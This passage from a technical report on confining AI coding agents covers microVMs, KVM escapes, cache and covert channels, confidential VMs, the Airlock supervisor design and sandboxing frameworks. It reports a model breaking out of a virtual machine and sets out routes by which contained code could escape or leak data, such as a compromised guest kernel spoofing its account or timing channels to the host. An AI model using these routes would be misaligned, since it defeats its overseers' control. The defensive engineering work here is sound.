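| Hyper-V with WSL2 | Linux distributions | Windows drives and programs, by default | Unsuitable as installed |
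| Hyperlight | Specially built functions | Registered host functions | Cannot run the tests |

### The tests in a Firecracker microVM

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox for a case almost identical to the running example. Each job gets a Firecracker 1.17.0 virtual machine with three disks and no network card, connected to the host only through vsock. The configuration below does the same for the test step but divides the disks differently.

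```
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "/vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "console=ttyS0 reboot=k panic=1 pci=off init=/sbin/guest-agent"
  },
  "drives": [
    { "drive_id": "system", "path_on_host": "/system.ext4",
      "is_root_device": true, "is_read_only": true },
    { "drive_id": "packages", "path_on_host": "/packages.ext4",
      "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": true },
    { "drive_id": "work", "path_on_host": "/work.ext4",
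      "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": false }
  ],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 4, "mem_size_mib": 8192 },
  "vsock": { "guest_cid": 3, "uds_path": "/agent.sock" }
}
```

The developer must supply `guest-agent`, a small program that mounts the disks, receives commands over vsock and starts `pytest` under an unprivileged account. The jailer then starts Firecracker:

```
jailer --id fix-test-1 --exec-file /usr/local/bin/firecracker \
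  --uid 30001 --gid 30001 --new-pid-ns \
  --netns /var/run/netns/empty \
  --cgroup-version 2 --cgroup memory.max=9G --cgroup pids.max=32 \
  -- --no-api --config-file /vm.json
```

The guest keeps its disks, the vsock connection, a serial console for start-up messages and the key that resets the machine. It has no network card, PCI bus or optional memory devices, and Firecracker does not provide a screen, USB or sound. Without a network card, the tests cannot even look up a domain name. Over vsock, they can reach only the host programs that listen for them.

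Fixing the size of the virtual machine and its disk enforces several limits from the specification. The VMM gives the guest only four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, and the tests cannot write more than 20 GB if `work.ext4` is a 20 GB file. Too many processes will exhaust the guest, not the host, but a limit of 500 inside the guest still makes failures easier to understand. After 15 minutes the harness kills the Firecracker process, which stops everything in the guest.

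Host rules confine the VMM itself. The jailer starts as root to build the file tree and join the empty network namespace, then switches to account 30001 before running Firecracker. The harness must place the guest's kernel, the disk images and `vm.json` in that tree beforehand. The process limit of 32 leaves room for little beyond Firecracker's threads. The `--no-api` option disables the interface for changing the machine while it runs. The first version of Tracekit Box did not use the jailer and relied on Firecracker's default system call filter, so the VMM kept all the file access of the account that started it.

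The guest gets a copy of the repository on the `work` disk. Firecracker offers disks instead of shared folders because file systems are large and complicated, and a shared folder would let the guest send path lookups, renames and permission changes to the host's file-system code. The copy can omit whatever the tests don't need. Ghosh leaves out the `.git` directory and all credential files, so the tests have no Git hooks to tamper with. libkrun and Apple's framework support shared folders, which avoid the copying and show edits immediately but increase the attack surface.

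After the run, the harness must not mount `work.ext4` on the host, because the host's kernel would then interpret a file system that hostile code may have written, which is the exposure that the disk was meant to avoid. In Tracekit Box, a program in the guest works out the changes and sends them to the host as a patch over vsock. The host treats every message from that program as hostile.

The code that handles those messages is also part of the trusted computing base. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of Go, half as many lines as Firecracker had in 2020. Ghosh, who wrote and tested the system himself, reports that testing its parsers and filters with random input produced nine findings, all since fixed, and that the complete system passed 13 checks on real hardware. A `guest-agent` written by another developer is likely to have similar faults.

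### Nested virtualisation

Many rented servers are themselves virtual machines. To start Firecracker on one, a developer needs *nested virtualisation*, in which the provider's hypervisor imitates the processor's virtualisation features for its guest. Exits from the inner guest go to the outer hypervisor first, which slows them down. The outer hypervisor must also combine page tables from both levels, so hostile code can reach some of KVM's most intricate parts.

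Amazon avoids this by running Lambda's microVMs directly on physical machines. A team without physical machines can rent a separate virtual machine for each task, which makes the provider's hypervisor the boundary, or use gVisor's systrap mode inside one. On a host that runs the agent's guests, nested virtualisation should be off unless the tests themselves have to start virtual machines. Linux enables it by default in current kernels, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* gives the settings that disable it:

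```
options kvm-intel nested=0
options kvm-amd nested=0
```

### GPU passthrough

With *GPU passthrough*, the host gives a whole graphics card to one guest, and the IOMMU limits the card to that guest's memory. The card's driver runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in the driver endangers the guest rather than the host. This is better than gVisor's arrangement, where commands from the tests reach a driver in the host's kernel.

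Passthrough, however, gives the tests direct control of a graphics card, which is complicated hardware with its own firmware and memory. The operator has to reset the card before another guest uses it and trust that the reset removes everything the previous guest left there. Passthrough also needs support from every layer of software. For example, the July release of KubeVirt (2026), which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes clusters, had to fix GPU passthrough on some Arm servers. Firecracker's minimal design does not support graphics cards, so a team that needs one usually uses QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor.

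### Whether a virtual machine settles the matter

In a test published in August 2026, a cyber-capable model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the tester as concluding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface for such a model, and that even a display adds some. Schneier himself comments that using a virtual machine to contain an AI agent won't work.

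That is too broad. The tester attributes the result to attack surface, and an off-the-shelf machine has far more of it than the guest configured above, which has no display, no network card and few other devices. The result is a good reason to remove devices. It also weakens Fedora Magazine's advice to run dangerous software in a full virtual machine or a cloud one. A full virtual machine on the same laptop may well expose more code than a microVM. A cloud machine does help, because the laptop's files are not on it.

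Removing devices does not protect against flaws in KVM, which lies beneath every VMM on Linux. The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three serious ones in the summer of 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes the June one as the first public demonstration of an escape from a KVM guest on Arm processors. The July flaw affected Intel and AMD machines and, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), had been in the kernel since 2010. Cozystack, a platform for running clusters, reported a working exploit, and some reports claimed a full one, but Ubuntu said only that the published code crashed the host. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported another escape on the same processors.

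Both flaws on Intel and AMD involved nested virtualisation, which the test suite never needs. Turning it off would have protected the running example, but a business that depends on it would lose the services that need it. For example, the training site iximiuz Labs took its course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* offline after disabling nested virtualisation for security reasons.

The defence against the Arm flaw is to update the right kernel. Ubuntu stresses that the July fix belongs in the hypervisor's kernel, so updating the guest does not help, and cloud customers have to rely on their provider. Fixed Linux kernels appeared two days before the July disclosure, but Talos Linux, which Cozystack's machines run, had no release with the fix when Cozystack published its advisory. Operators there needed a temporary measure at once. A team that runs unvetted code should therefore know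 in advance how to switch off a feature or stop starting guests while it waits for a fix.

The jailer would not have contained these escapes, because they lead directly to the host's kernel rather than to the VMM process. A second layer inside the guest might have helped, because the flaws on Intel and AMD and the one in Firecracker's PCI code all required administrator or kernel rights in the guest. If `pytest` runs under an unprivileged account in the guest, preferably in bubblewrap, hostile code first has to defeat the guest's kernel. That kernel may not hold against a capable attacker, but the extra layer adds very little overhead.

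How much an attacker gains by escaping the virtual machine depends on the host. On the developer's laptop, the attacker can reach the SSH key, the other repositories and the harness with its approvals. On a separate machine that holds only disk images for the current task, the attacker gets a copy of the repository they already had, although they may still be able to reach other systems from there. For familiar packages, a trimmed microVM on an up-to-date laptop is a strong boundary. When the agent may install packages nobody has vetted, the developer should move the guest to a host without credentials, leave the harness and the database where they are, and allow the new host to connect only to what the task needs.

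## Shared hardware and confidential virtual machines

The processor keeps a guest's memory separate from the host's, but guest and host still share *caches*, small fast memories that hold recently used data. Reading from a cache is much faster than reading from main memory, and a program can measure the difference. An indirect trace like this is called a *side channel* when it lets one program infer data that it cannot read directly.

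AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, which describes how Amazon's cloud division separates its customers' virtual machines, gives a simple example of a side channel. A program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the correct first character takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who can time the responses can find the password character by character.

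Two guests on one processor can leak information to each other through the shared cache. Each guest's reads push some of the other's data out of the cache. Slower reads in one guest can therefore reveal something about which memory the other used, and that may depend on a secret. Processors make the leak worse by executing instructions before confirming that they are needed. They discard the results of unneeded instructions, but data those instructions loaded can stay in the cache. The hypervisor's page table does not prevent these leaks, because the attacking guest reads only pages it is allowed to read.

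Researchers keep finding such leaks. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) used automated testing to find four new ones, including one on an AMD processor that could let a virtual machine infer data another had recently used. It also reproduced six known flaws in earlier patches, so an installed fix may be incomplete. Another weakness, in many AMD and Intel processors, lets a virtual machine influence the guesses the processor makes for the VMM. An updated Linux kernel clears those guesses by default before the VMM runs, according to *VMSCAPE* in the kernel documentation.

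The specification for the coding agent excludes side channels, but they matter more on a server that runs many tasks. Suppose the same hostile package is in two guests, one that tests private source code and has no network access, and another that installs packages and does. The copy in the first guest could vary its use of the cache while the copy in the second times its own reads, slowly passing the source code to a guest that can send it out. This is a *covert channel*, a side channel that both ends operate on purpose.

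### What operators do about it

The closest sharing comes from *simultaneous multithreading* (SMT), in which one processor core runs two or more threads at once. The threads share the core's first two levels of cache and other internal buffers. Clearing the caches at every task switch would otherwise protect the next task, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, this fails with SMT because the threads switch at different times.

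Dedicated cores avoid the problem by removing the sharing of cores, so the protection does not depend on a patch for each new flaw. AWS says it gives most of its virtual machines whole cores for as long as they run. Its cheaper "burstable" machines may use the same core one after another, and AWS says it clears the core's internal state between them. Some machines still share the larger third-level cache, although customers can rent an entire server to avoid that too.

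A team with its own host can use *core scheduling*, which lets the hardware threads of a core run only tasks from the same trusted group at the same time. The launcher creates a group before it starts the VMM, and all the VMM's threads inherit it. If no other task in the group is ready, the core's second hardware thread stays idle. The Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling* warns that the kernel treats all tasks as one trusted group until a program creates others, so kernel support alone offers no protection. Even with groups, a guest on one hardware thread may be able to attack the kernel while the kernel runs on the other. Only turning SMT off fully prevents attacks between hardware threads, but it slows some workloads considerably.

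The Flatcar project, which makes a Linux distribution for servers, recommends turning SMT off on affected Intel processors if a physical host runs untrusted virtual machines and has no other protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* lists the kernel option `mitigations=auto,nosmt` as giving full protection between threads, but this option turns SMT off only when a known flaw requires it. The project points out that this leaves hosts exposed to unknown flaws. A separate `nosmt` option turns SMT off regardless.

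*Memory deduplication*, in which the host keeps one copy of identical memory pages for several guests, is easier to give up. The kernel must copy a shared page before a guest can write to it, so a guest can time its writes to find out whether a neighbour holds the same data. *prod host setup*, a copy of Firecracker's guide to production hosts, recommends disabling the feature. Firecracker adds no defences of its own against leaks in the processor and relies on the kernel and on processor updates.

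On a Linux host, the settings are:

```
# Kernel command line: keep all mitigations, turn SMT off
mitigations=auto nosmt

# As root: stop merging pages and separate those already merged
echo 2 > /sys/kernel/mm/ksm/run

# List known processor flaws and the state of each mitigation
grep . /sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/*
```

Shared files leave one more channel. The host keeps recently read file data in its *page cache*, so a second guest that reads the same disk image gets the data faster. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports measurements of this timing signal across containers and virtual machines, but not a complete attack. Stronger isolation weakened the signal but did not remove it while both sides used the same host file. In the Firecracker example, the read-only `packages.ext4` disk would create this channel if several guests used it. One developer's tasks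 can usually share the disk safely, but each customer of a hosted service should have a separate copy.

### Confidential virtual machines

These measures protect a guest from its neighbours, but the host can still read and change all of an ordinary guest's memory. In a *confidential VM*, the processor encrypts the guest's memory and prevents the host from reading or altering the guest's private pages and registers. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. The hypervisor still starts the guest and gives it memory and processor time, but a trusted intermediary limits what the hypervisor can do. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, call this intermediary the security manager and note that some platforms implement it in hardware and others in software.

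Arm CCA divides the machine into four *worlds*. The host runs in the Normal world, and confidential VMs, which Arm calls Realms, run in the Realm world. The Secure world holds older trusted services, and firmware in the Root world switches between the others. A small piece of firmware, the *Realm Management Monitor* (RMM), manages the Realms.

In the earlier page-table example, the hypervisor wrote the entry that led from guest-physical page 3 to host page 58. Under CCA, the hypervisor can offer page 58 but cannot write the entry itself. The RMM checks the request and writes the entry, and the Root firmware marks the page as Realm memory. If the host then tries to read page 58, the processor blocks the read. *CAEC* (2025), a system for communication between Realms, relies on the same division of work, in which the hypervisor manages resources and the RMM validates every request that concerns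 a Realm.

The host can still stop the guest or deny it processor time, and side-channel attacks remain possible. The protection may also not cover a graphics card. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, Arm CCA by itself covers only what runs on the processor, so a separate graphics card needs its own protected mode.

### Attestation

The host also loads the guest's kernel, and could load an altered one. *Attestation* lets somebody elsewhere check what started before sending it a secret:

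1. While the host loads the guest, the platform computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the guest's initial code, data and configuration.
2. The verifier, for example a server that holds the company's source code, sends the guest a random number.
3. The guest asks the platform for a token. The platform puts the measurement and the random number into it and signs it with a key that the host cannot use.
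4. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the measurement. If all three match, it sends the source code over an encrypted connection to that guest.

An altered kernel produces a different measurement, and the random number prevents the host from reusing an old token. *Sharing is caring* (2026) explains that a CCA token contains a Realm Initial Measurement, which serves as the Realm's fixed identity, and further measurements that can be extended while the Realm runs. The initial measurement identifies the software that the Realm started with, and it stays the same even if hostile input later takes over that software.

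### Why one confidential VM does not confine an agent

Kleen and Reshetova, in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, give the main goal of TDX as removing the guest's need to trust the host and the VMM. The coding agent poses the opposite problem, because a hostile package inside the guest may attack the host, or the supervisor that decides what the agent may do. (The supervisor here is the program that enforces the agent's policy, whether or not it is part of the harness.)

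A confidential VM confines the agent about as well as an ordinary VM with the same devices, and its encryption adds nothing to that confinement. If the supervisor is in the same confidential VM, code that takes over the guest kernel also takes over the policy, the credentials and the log.

The operator may even lose some control. Security tools on a host can normally inspect a guest's memory for signs of an attack, but *RealmEye* (2026) explains that this method fails under CCA because the hypervisor cannot read a Realm's memory or registers.

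A company may still want a confidential VM to protect the agent's data. If the agent runs in one on a rented server, the provider's staff cannot simply read the source code from memory, and neither can another customer's guest that has broken out to the host. The company still needs a separate mechanism to confine the agent.

### Airlock: a second confidential VM for the supervisor

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (November 2026) protect the supervisor from the agent by running each in a separate confidential VM. They assume that the agent has already taken over its guest's kernel and may have help from a hostile host.

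| Part | What it contains | Whether Airlock's guarantees depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload VM | The agent, its tools, and a small broker that intercepts network calls | No |
| Airlock VM | Policies, credentials, the log, and the services that supply files and network access | Yes |
| Host | The hypervisor and VMM, which allot memory and processor time | No, but it can stop everything |
| Processor and firmware | Arm CCA, with a modified RMM | Yes |

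The supervisor and broker come from OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents. The workload VM has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has two virtual devices, one for sockets and one for files, and the Airlock VM serves both. The devices keep the virtio request format, but their queues are in memory that only these two VMs can access, a technique Airlock takes from CAEC.

To set this up, each VM gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other VM by its measurement. If the policies agree, the RMM opens the shared memory and cuts off any memory that the workload VM shares with the host. Nobody can change an installed policy, and the Airlock VM's attestation token covers it.

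In the running example, the push would then work like this:

1. `git` tries to connect to the Git server. The broker intercepts the call and sends it to the supervisor through the socket device.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy.
3. The Airlock VM records the connection in an append-only ledger in Microsoft's cloud and waits for the receipt.
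4. The supervisor opens the connection through the Airlock VM's own network card. The agent has only a fake token, which the supervisor replaces with the real one.

Hostile code that takes over the broker can send any request, but the supervisor checks each one. The agent never holds the real token, although Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving server could repeat the token in a reply.

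File requests also go to the Airlock VM, which checks them against a list of permitted paths. This check still runs after the workload's kernel is compromised, but it seems weaker than the network check because its rules apply to particular user accounts, and the workload's kernel reports which account made each request. A compromised kernel could therefore report that a request came from the most privileged account in the workload VM and receive that account's access. If the agent must never read a file, developers should keep that file out of the exported directory.

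### What Airlock assumes and excludes

If the processor, the firmware and the Airlock VM are not compromised, Abdollahi and colleagues promise that the policy still applies to every file and network request after the agent takes over its VM, that the agent cannot read the credentials directly or change the log, and that the host cannot read or alter the traffic between the two VMs. If the Airlock VM is compromised later, the entries already in the outside ledger survive, but the attacker may be able to erase a few seconds' records of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests that had not yet reached the ledger.

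The trusted computing base is smaller than with an ordinary hypervisor, but it still includes a full Linux kernel in the Airlock VM. Airlock also adds about 12,600 lines of code across the firmware, kernels, VMM and services, though not all of this code is in trusted parts. The agent could still break in through an error in the services that handle its file and socket requests.

Airlock does not prevent the agent from misusing permitted services. If the agent pushes harmful code to the repository, the ledger will record the connection but not whether the code is harmful. Airlock also does not address physical attacks or denial of service, and it needs another system to protect stored data against a host that restores an old copy of the disk.

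Timing channels remain too. The workload VM still exits to the host when it accesses some device settings, and an agent working with a hostile host could encode data in those accesses or in their timing. On current interrupt controllers, the host can also see that one VM is signalling the other. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a newer controller, GICv5, to hide this signalling.

### Measurements on a development board

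No commercial processor with CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock. They used QEMU, which can emulate CCA, to check that it worked, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board. The board lacks CCA's hardware checks, so software imitates the Realm world, and they call their results a best-effort approximation.

They first measured how long one VM takes to signal the other and receive a reply. The median over 50,000 rounds was 9.9 microseconds when the RMM delivered the signals and 38.5 microseconds when the host did.

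Compared with sockets between two processes in the same VM, Airlock's sockets were slightly faster for very short messages, but their throughput was 51 to 70% lower. They still reached at least 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's network card can carry, so downloads from the internet would rarely reach this limit.

File access depended on the pattern of use:

| File operation | Change compared with direct disk access |
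|---|---|
| Reading cached data | Within 1% |
| Reading 1 MB blocks from disk | 3 to 6% lower throughput |
| Writing 1 MB blocks to disk | 10% lower throughput |
| Writing 4 KB blocks to disk | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer delay |
| Writing 4 KB and waiting until the disk has stored it | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |

A test suite that mostly reads source files would hardly slow down, but one that starts a database would slow noticeably, because databases wait for the disk after each transaction.

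The researchers also ran 12 tasks from a benchmark for personal agents, six times each, with OpenClaw as the agent. Average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The model's computation took most of that time, but the time spent on the machine itself rose by 33%, so a coding agent with a long test suite may see a larger total slowdown. With the ledger on, each new encrypted connection took another 259 milliseconds on average, so a package installation that opens 40 connections in sequence would take about ten seconds longer.

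Abdollahi and colleagues evaluated the design's function and speed but did not test its security by trying to break out. They support their guarantees by reasoning from the architecture.

Airlock does not yet have versions for AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. They would need cooperation from both manufacturers, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect the AMD version to be harder. Even on Arm, Airlock needs a modified RMM, which most teams that rent servers cannot install themselves.

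Moving the guest to a separate host without credentials, as the previous section recommends for unvetted packages, already provides much of the same separation. This separation holds after an escape only if something outside the agent's host, such as a network switch, blocks every connection from that host except the one to the supervisor.

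## What a sandboxing framework adds to these facilities

An *isolation facility* is a mechanism of the kernel, processor or hypervisor that limits what code can reach. It works on any program, and its rules refer only to things like directories, addresses, system call numbers and memory pages. A *sandboxing framework* is software that stores a policy for an agent and translates it into settings for these facilities. It also creates and deletes the environments, supplies credentials, and gives the harness an interface for running commands in them. The framework relies on the facilities to block forbidden actions, or on a program such as a proxy that it has placed on the sandbox's only way out.

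Some products that govern agents use no isolation facility. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating-system layer for agents, quotes Microsoft's description of its Agent Governance Toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. A reviewer should therefore first find out which isolation facilities a framework uses.

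### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell is an open-source runtime that puts a whole harness, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, in a sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues, who built Airlock on it, describe four main components. For the coding agent, they would work together like this:

1. The developer gives the *gateway*, the only component that users deal with, a policy and the credentials for the Git server, and asks it to create the agent.
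2. A *compute driver* sets up two separate runtimes, for example two containers, one for the agent and one for its *supervisor*. It also blocks every network path out of the agent's container except the one to the supervisor.
3. In the agent's container, a small unprivileged process, the *broker*, applies Landlock rules for files and starts the harness as its child. Using seccomp, it catches every socket call and forwards it to the supervisor.
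4. When `git push` tries to connect, the supervisor compares the destination with the policy, opens the real connection, adds the credentials and relays the data.

The block in step 2 is essential because it still holds if hostile code takes over the broker.

In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor that ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. By October, NVIDIA's product page placed the supervisor outside the agent's workload. Users may want to check which arrangement their version has, because code that takes over a supervisor can change the policy it applies.

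A sandbox's file and process rules are fixed when it starts, but its network rules and credentials can change while it runs. An update could therefore cut off network access after installation, before the tests run. The coding agent still needs separate sandboxes for installation and testing, because only the tests may have access to the source code and the file rules cannot change between the two steps.

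An agent can also respond to a refusal by proposing a policy change, which a person approves or rejects, according to *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*, a post by the networking vendor Tigera about an early version of OpenShell. To help with that decision, OpenShell's *policy prover* uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a limit the operator has set. If they don't, it gives a specific action that would exceed the limit.

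NVIDIA tested policy approval in ten 30-minute and two 2-hour sessions, in which agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This result is encouraging, but a much simpler check than the prover could have caught a malformed proposal, and the sessions did not test whether the sandbox itself confines agents.

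How well OpenShell confines an agent depends largely on the compute driver, which can be Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or virtual machines. NVIDIA leaves the runtime to the platform that supplies it. With ordinary Docker containers, hostile code still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so saying that an agent runs in OpenShell doesn't fully describe how it is confined.

NVIDIA (2026) also offers a reference design that adds a monitor on a separate network processor. (It is called Sentry but is unrelated to gVisor's Sentry.) NVIDIA compares agents to web pages, which became safe to open once browsers stopped trusting the code in them. A monitor on separate hardware may survive an attack on the host and cut off the host's traffic, but from the network it cannot block file access inside the sandbox.

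### Anthropic's sandbox-runtime

Sandbox-runtime, or `srt`, is a much smaller framework, which Anthropic publishes as a separate package. It has no gateway and consists mostly of existing parts. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, where the relay program `socat` carries network traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes the seccomp filter that blocks UNIX sockets as optional, but a developer should treat it as compulsory on a machine with Docker, because the Docker daemon takes commands over a UNIX socket.

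The package can confine whole agents, local MCP servers and arbitrary processes as well as shell commands, according to PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)*, the page for a Python version that mirrors Anthropic's. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party guide, describes network access as blocked unless explicitly allowed, while file rules start with denials and then allow exceptions. It also mentions an alpha Windows version.

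Even a thin framework can translate a policy wrongly. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that sandbox-runtime versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce network isolation if the policy listed no allowed domains. A policy meant to block all network access could therefore leave the network open. The test step of the running example has that policy, and its settings file would have looked correct.

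### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines, in groups called *pods*. Its Agent Sandbox project adds an object type, `Sandbox`, for a single long-lived environment with a stable identity. Extensions provide templates, claims for requesting a sandbox, and pools of sandboxes started in advance.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives a hardened example for generated code. Adapted to the coding agent, it looks like this:

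```
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata: {name: fix-test-1}
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      volumes:
        - {name: work, emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 20Gi}}
        - {name: tmp, emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 1Gi}}
      containers:
        - name: tools
          image: registry.internal/test-image@sha256:<digest>
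          workingDir: /workspace
          volumeMounts:
            - {name: work, mountPath: /workspace}
            - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
          resources:
            limits: {cpu: "4", memory: 8Gi}
          securityContext:
            readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
            runAsNonRoot: true
            allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
            capabilities: {drop: [ALL]}
```

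The *runtime class* matters most because it selects the software that starts the pod, in this case gVisor. The cluster's class for Kata Containers would run the pod in a virtual machine instead. Without this line, the pod gets the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container. The `automountServiceAccountToken` setting keeps the pod from receiving a token that the tests could use to call the cluster's control interface.

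This manifest does not restrict the network. Podala Narasimha puts sandboxes in a part of the cluster that denies all traffic by default and adds a gateway that checks tool calls. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. The paper reports no measurements of attacks or slowdown, so the case for this arrangement rests on its design.

| Framework | Facilities it calls | What it adds | What it leaves unenforced |
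|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Landlock, seccomp, and the containers or virtual machines of the chosen driver | Central policies for many agents, a credential supply, rules for HTTP, GraphQL and MCP requests, the policy prover | The strength of the runtime underneath; harm done through permitted requests |
| sandbox-runtime | Seatbelt on macOS; namespaces through bubblewrap, and optionally seccomp, on Linux | One policy format for both systems, a proxy that filters host names | Limits on memory and process count; the contents of encrypted traffic |
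| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | gVisor or Kata through the runtime class; capabilities, seccomp and cgroups through Kubernetes | Creation and identity of sandboxes, templates, claims, pools | Rules for host names, credentials and tool calls, which need other software in the cluster |

### Hosted services

Hosted services choose the facilities for their customers. According to Wu and colleagues, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and E2B run each agent in a microVM with its own guest kernel. On such platforms, the harness shares the guest with the tools it starts. The microVM therefore protects the provider and its other customers, but it does not separate a hostile package from the harness or the credentials the harness holds.

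Customers of Anthropic's managed service can instead have the agent's tools run in a sandbox on their own infrastructure, or at a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*. A customer who uses one of these providers has to ask it which isolation boundary it uses, because Anthropic no longer determines that.

### One policy line on its way to the kernel

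Suppose the policy is that the agent may write only in the workspace. In Claude Code on Linux, the rule takes this route:

1. Writing in the working directory is the default. Claude Code adds any directories listed under `allowWrite`, as well as those that the permission rules for its editing tool allow. It merges these lists from all the settings files that apply, so one file cannot narrow what another has allowed simply by leaving a directory out.
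2. It turns each entry into a full path. The entry `.` means the repository in the project's settings but `~/.claude` in the user's own settings, so the same line can produce two different rules.
3. It protects its own settings files, because a command that could edit them could change its own policy.
4. Bubblewrap mounts the file tree read-only, then mounts the repository on top as writable, with the protected files read-only again.
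5. When a test opens a file for writing, the kernel finds the mount that holds the file and refuses if the mount is read-only.

For a repository named `shop`, the central part of the translation is roughly:

```
Policy   write: "."
Linux    --ro-bind / /  --bind /home/dev/shop /home/dev/shop
macOS    (allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/shop"))
```

OpenShell implements the same policy as a Landlock rule, and the Kubernetes example uses a writable volume in an otherwise read-only file tree.

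The kernel rule is dependable, but it covers less than the developer's sentence about the agent. It applies to one process tree, so it leaves out an editing tool that runs in the harness. The developer probably also meant that the agent should change nothing else, but the rule doesn't protect a database row or a branch on a Git server, because neither is a file it covers.

Network rules are harder to translate accurately, because the policy names a domain while the `connect` call contains a numeric address. A registry's address can change, and other sites may share it. Podala Narasimha therefore considers Kubernetes' standard network policies, which work with addresses, insufficient for outside services. Frameworks solve this by making a proxy the only route out of the sandbox and having it check the requested name against the list of allowed domains. Anthropic's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt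 traffic, so it relies on the name the program supplies. The documentation warns that confined code may therefore be able to reach unlisted hosts.

A harness can refuse an MCP tool that deletes records, but the tool's name is also lost by the time the request reaches the kernel, which handles only a process sending bytes over a connection. Zou and colleagues point out that middleware which inspects a tool's parameters does not restrict what the tool's child processes then do. Where the operator has configured it, OpenShell's supervisor recovers some of the lost information by reading HTTP, GraphQL and MCP requests, and can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. The May version could also check which program was connecting, so a policy could let `git` reach the Git server and refuse `pytest`, although a test may be able to start `git` itself.

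System calls contain no information about intent. Zou and colleagues note, for example, that a malicious instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no system call rule. They propose a mandatory layer that labels untrusted input, tracks it through the agent's memory, and ties permitted actions to system calls. Such a layer could ensure that a check always takes place, but parts of the check would have to interpret language and could be wrong in ways that a read-only mount cannot.

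A more modest remedy is to enforce the rule in a service that still has the information needed to apply it. In Podala Narasimha's example, the cluster's control interface refuses any agent request that would delete a workload or reduce it to zero copies, even if the agent has stolen a token and bypassed the gateway. A read-only database account similarly restricts the coding agent, as does a Git server that accepts pushes only to new branches.

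### Which tools the sandbox covers

Claude Code's documentation is unusually clear about the limits of its sandbox, which covers shell commands and their child processes. Everything else the agent does falls under other controls:

| Action | How Claude Code carries it out | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Run `pytest` | Shell command | The operating-system sandbox |
| Edit a source file | Built-in tool in the harness | Permission rules |
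| Query the database | MCP server | Permission rules for the call; the database account for the query |
| Start a test database in Docker | Shell command, but incompatible with the sandbox | Permission rules, then the Docker daemon |
| Operate a desktop application | Computer use on the user's real desktop | A prompt for each application |

A subagent's shell commands run in the same sandbox as the parent session, so delegating work does not weaken the confinement. Commands listed in `excludedCommands`, however, run outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests adding `docker` to this list and, on macOS, tools such as `gh` and `terraform` if they cannot verify encrypted connections. These programs often hold powerful credentials. A company can force the sandbox on for all its developers and fix the permitted domains, but it cannot stop a developer from adding entries to `excludedCommands`.

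A rule's coverage also depends on how the developer writes it. In Claude Code, a ban on reading `~/.ssh` restricts only shell commands if it is a sandbox setting (`denyRead`). A deny rule for the `Read` tool is better for secrets because it restricts the built-in tool and Claude Code also merges it into the sandbox.

The developer can cover more routes by running the entire Claude Code process inside sandbox-runtime, a container or a virtual machine. This also confines the file tools and any local MCP servers that the harness starts. OpenShell is designed to work this way. The drawback, as with the hosted services, is that the harness and the test code are inside the same boundary. A developer who wants to keep the harness outside can instead give each local MCP server its own sandbox. In the running example, the database server would need access to its own configuration and the database,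 but not to the repository.

### Framework or direct configuration

A framework saves work. The bubblewrap script for the tests covers a single step on Linux, and a team with Macs would have to write and maintain a second version in Apple's poorly documented profile language. Frameworks also provide features that the kernel lacks, such as filtering by host name and keeping real credentials outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says that the guardrails of tools such as Claude Code are inside the agent, while OpenShell puts the final control beyond the agent's reach. This description is fair for prompts and command rules, but less accurate for Claude Code's shell sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

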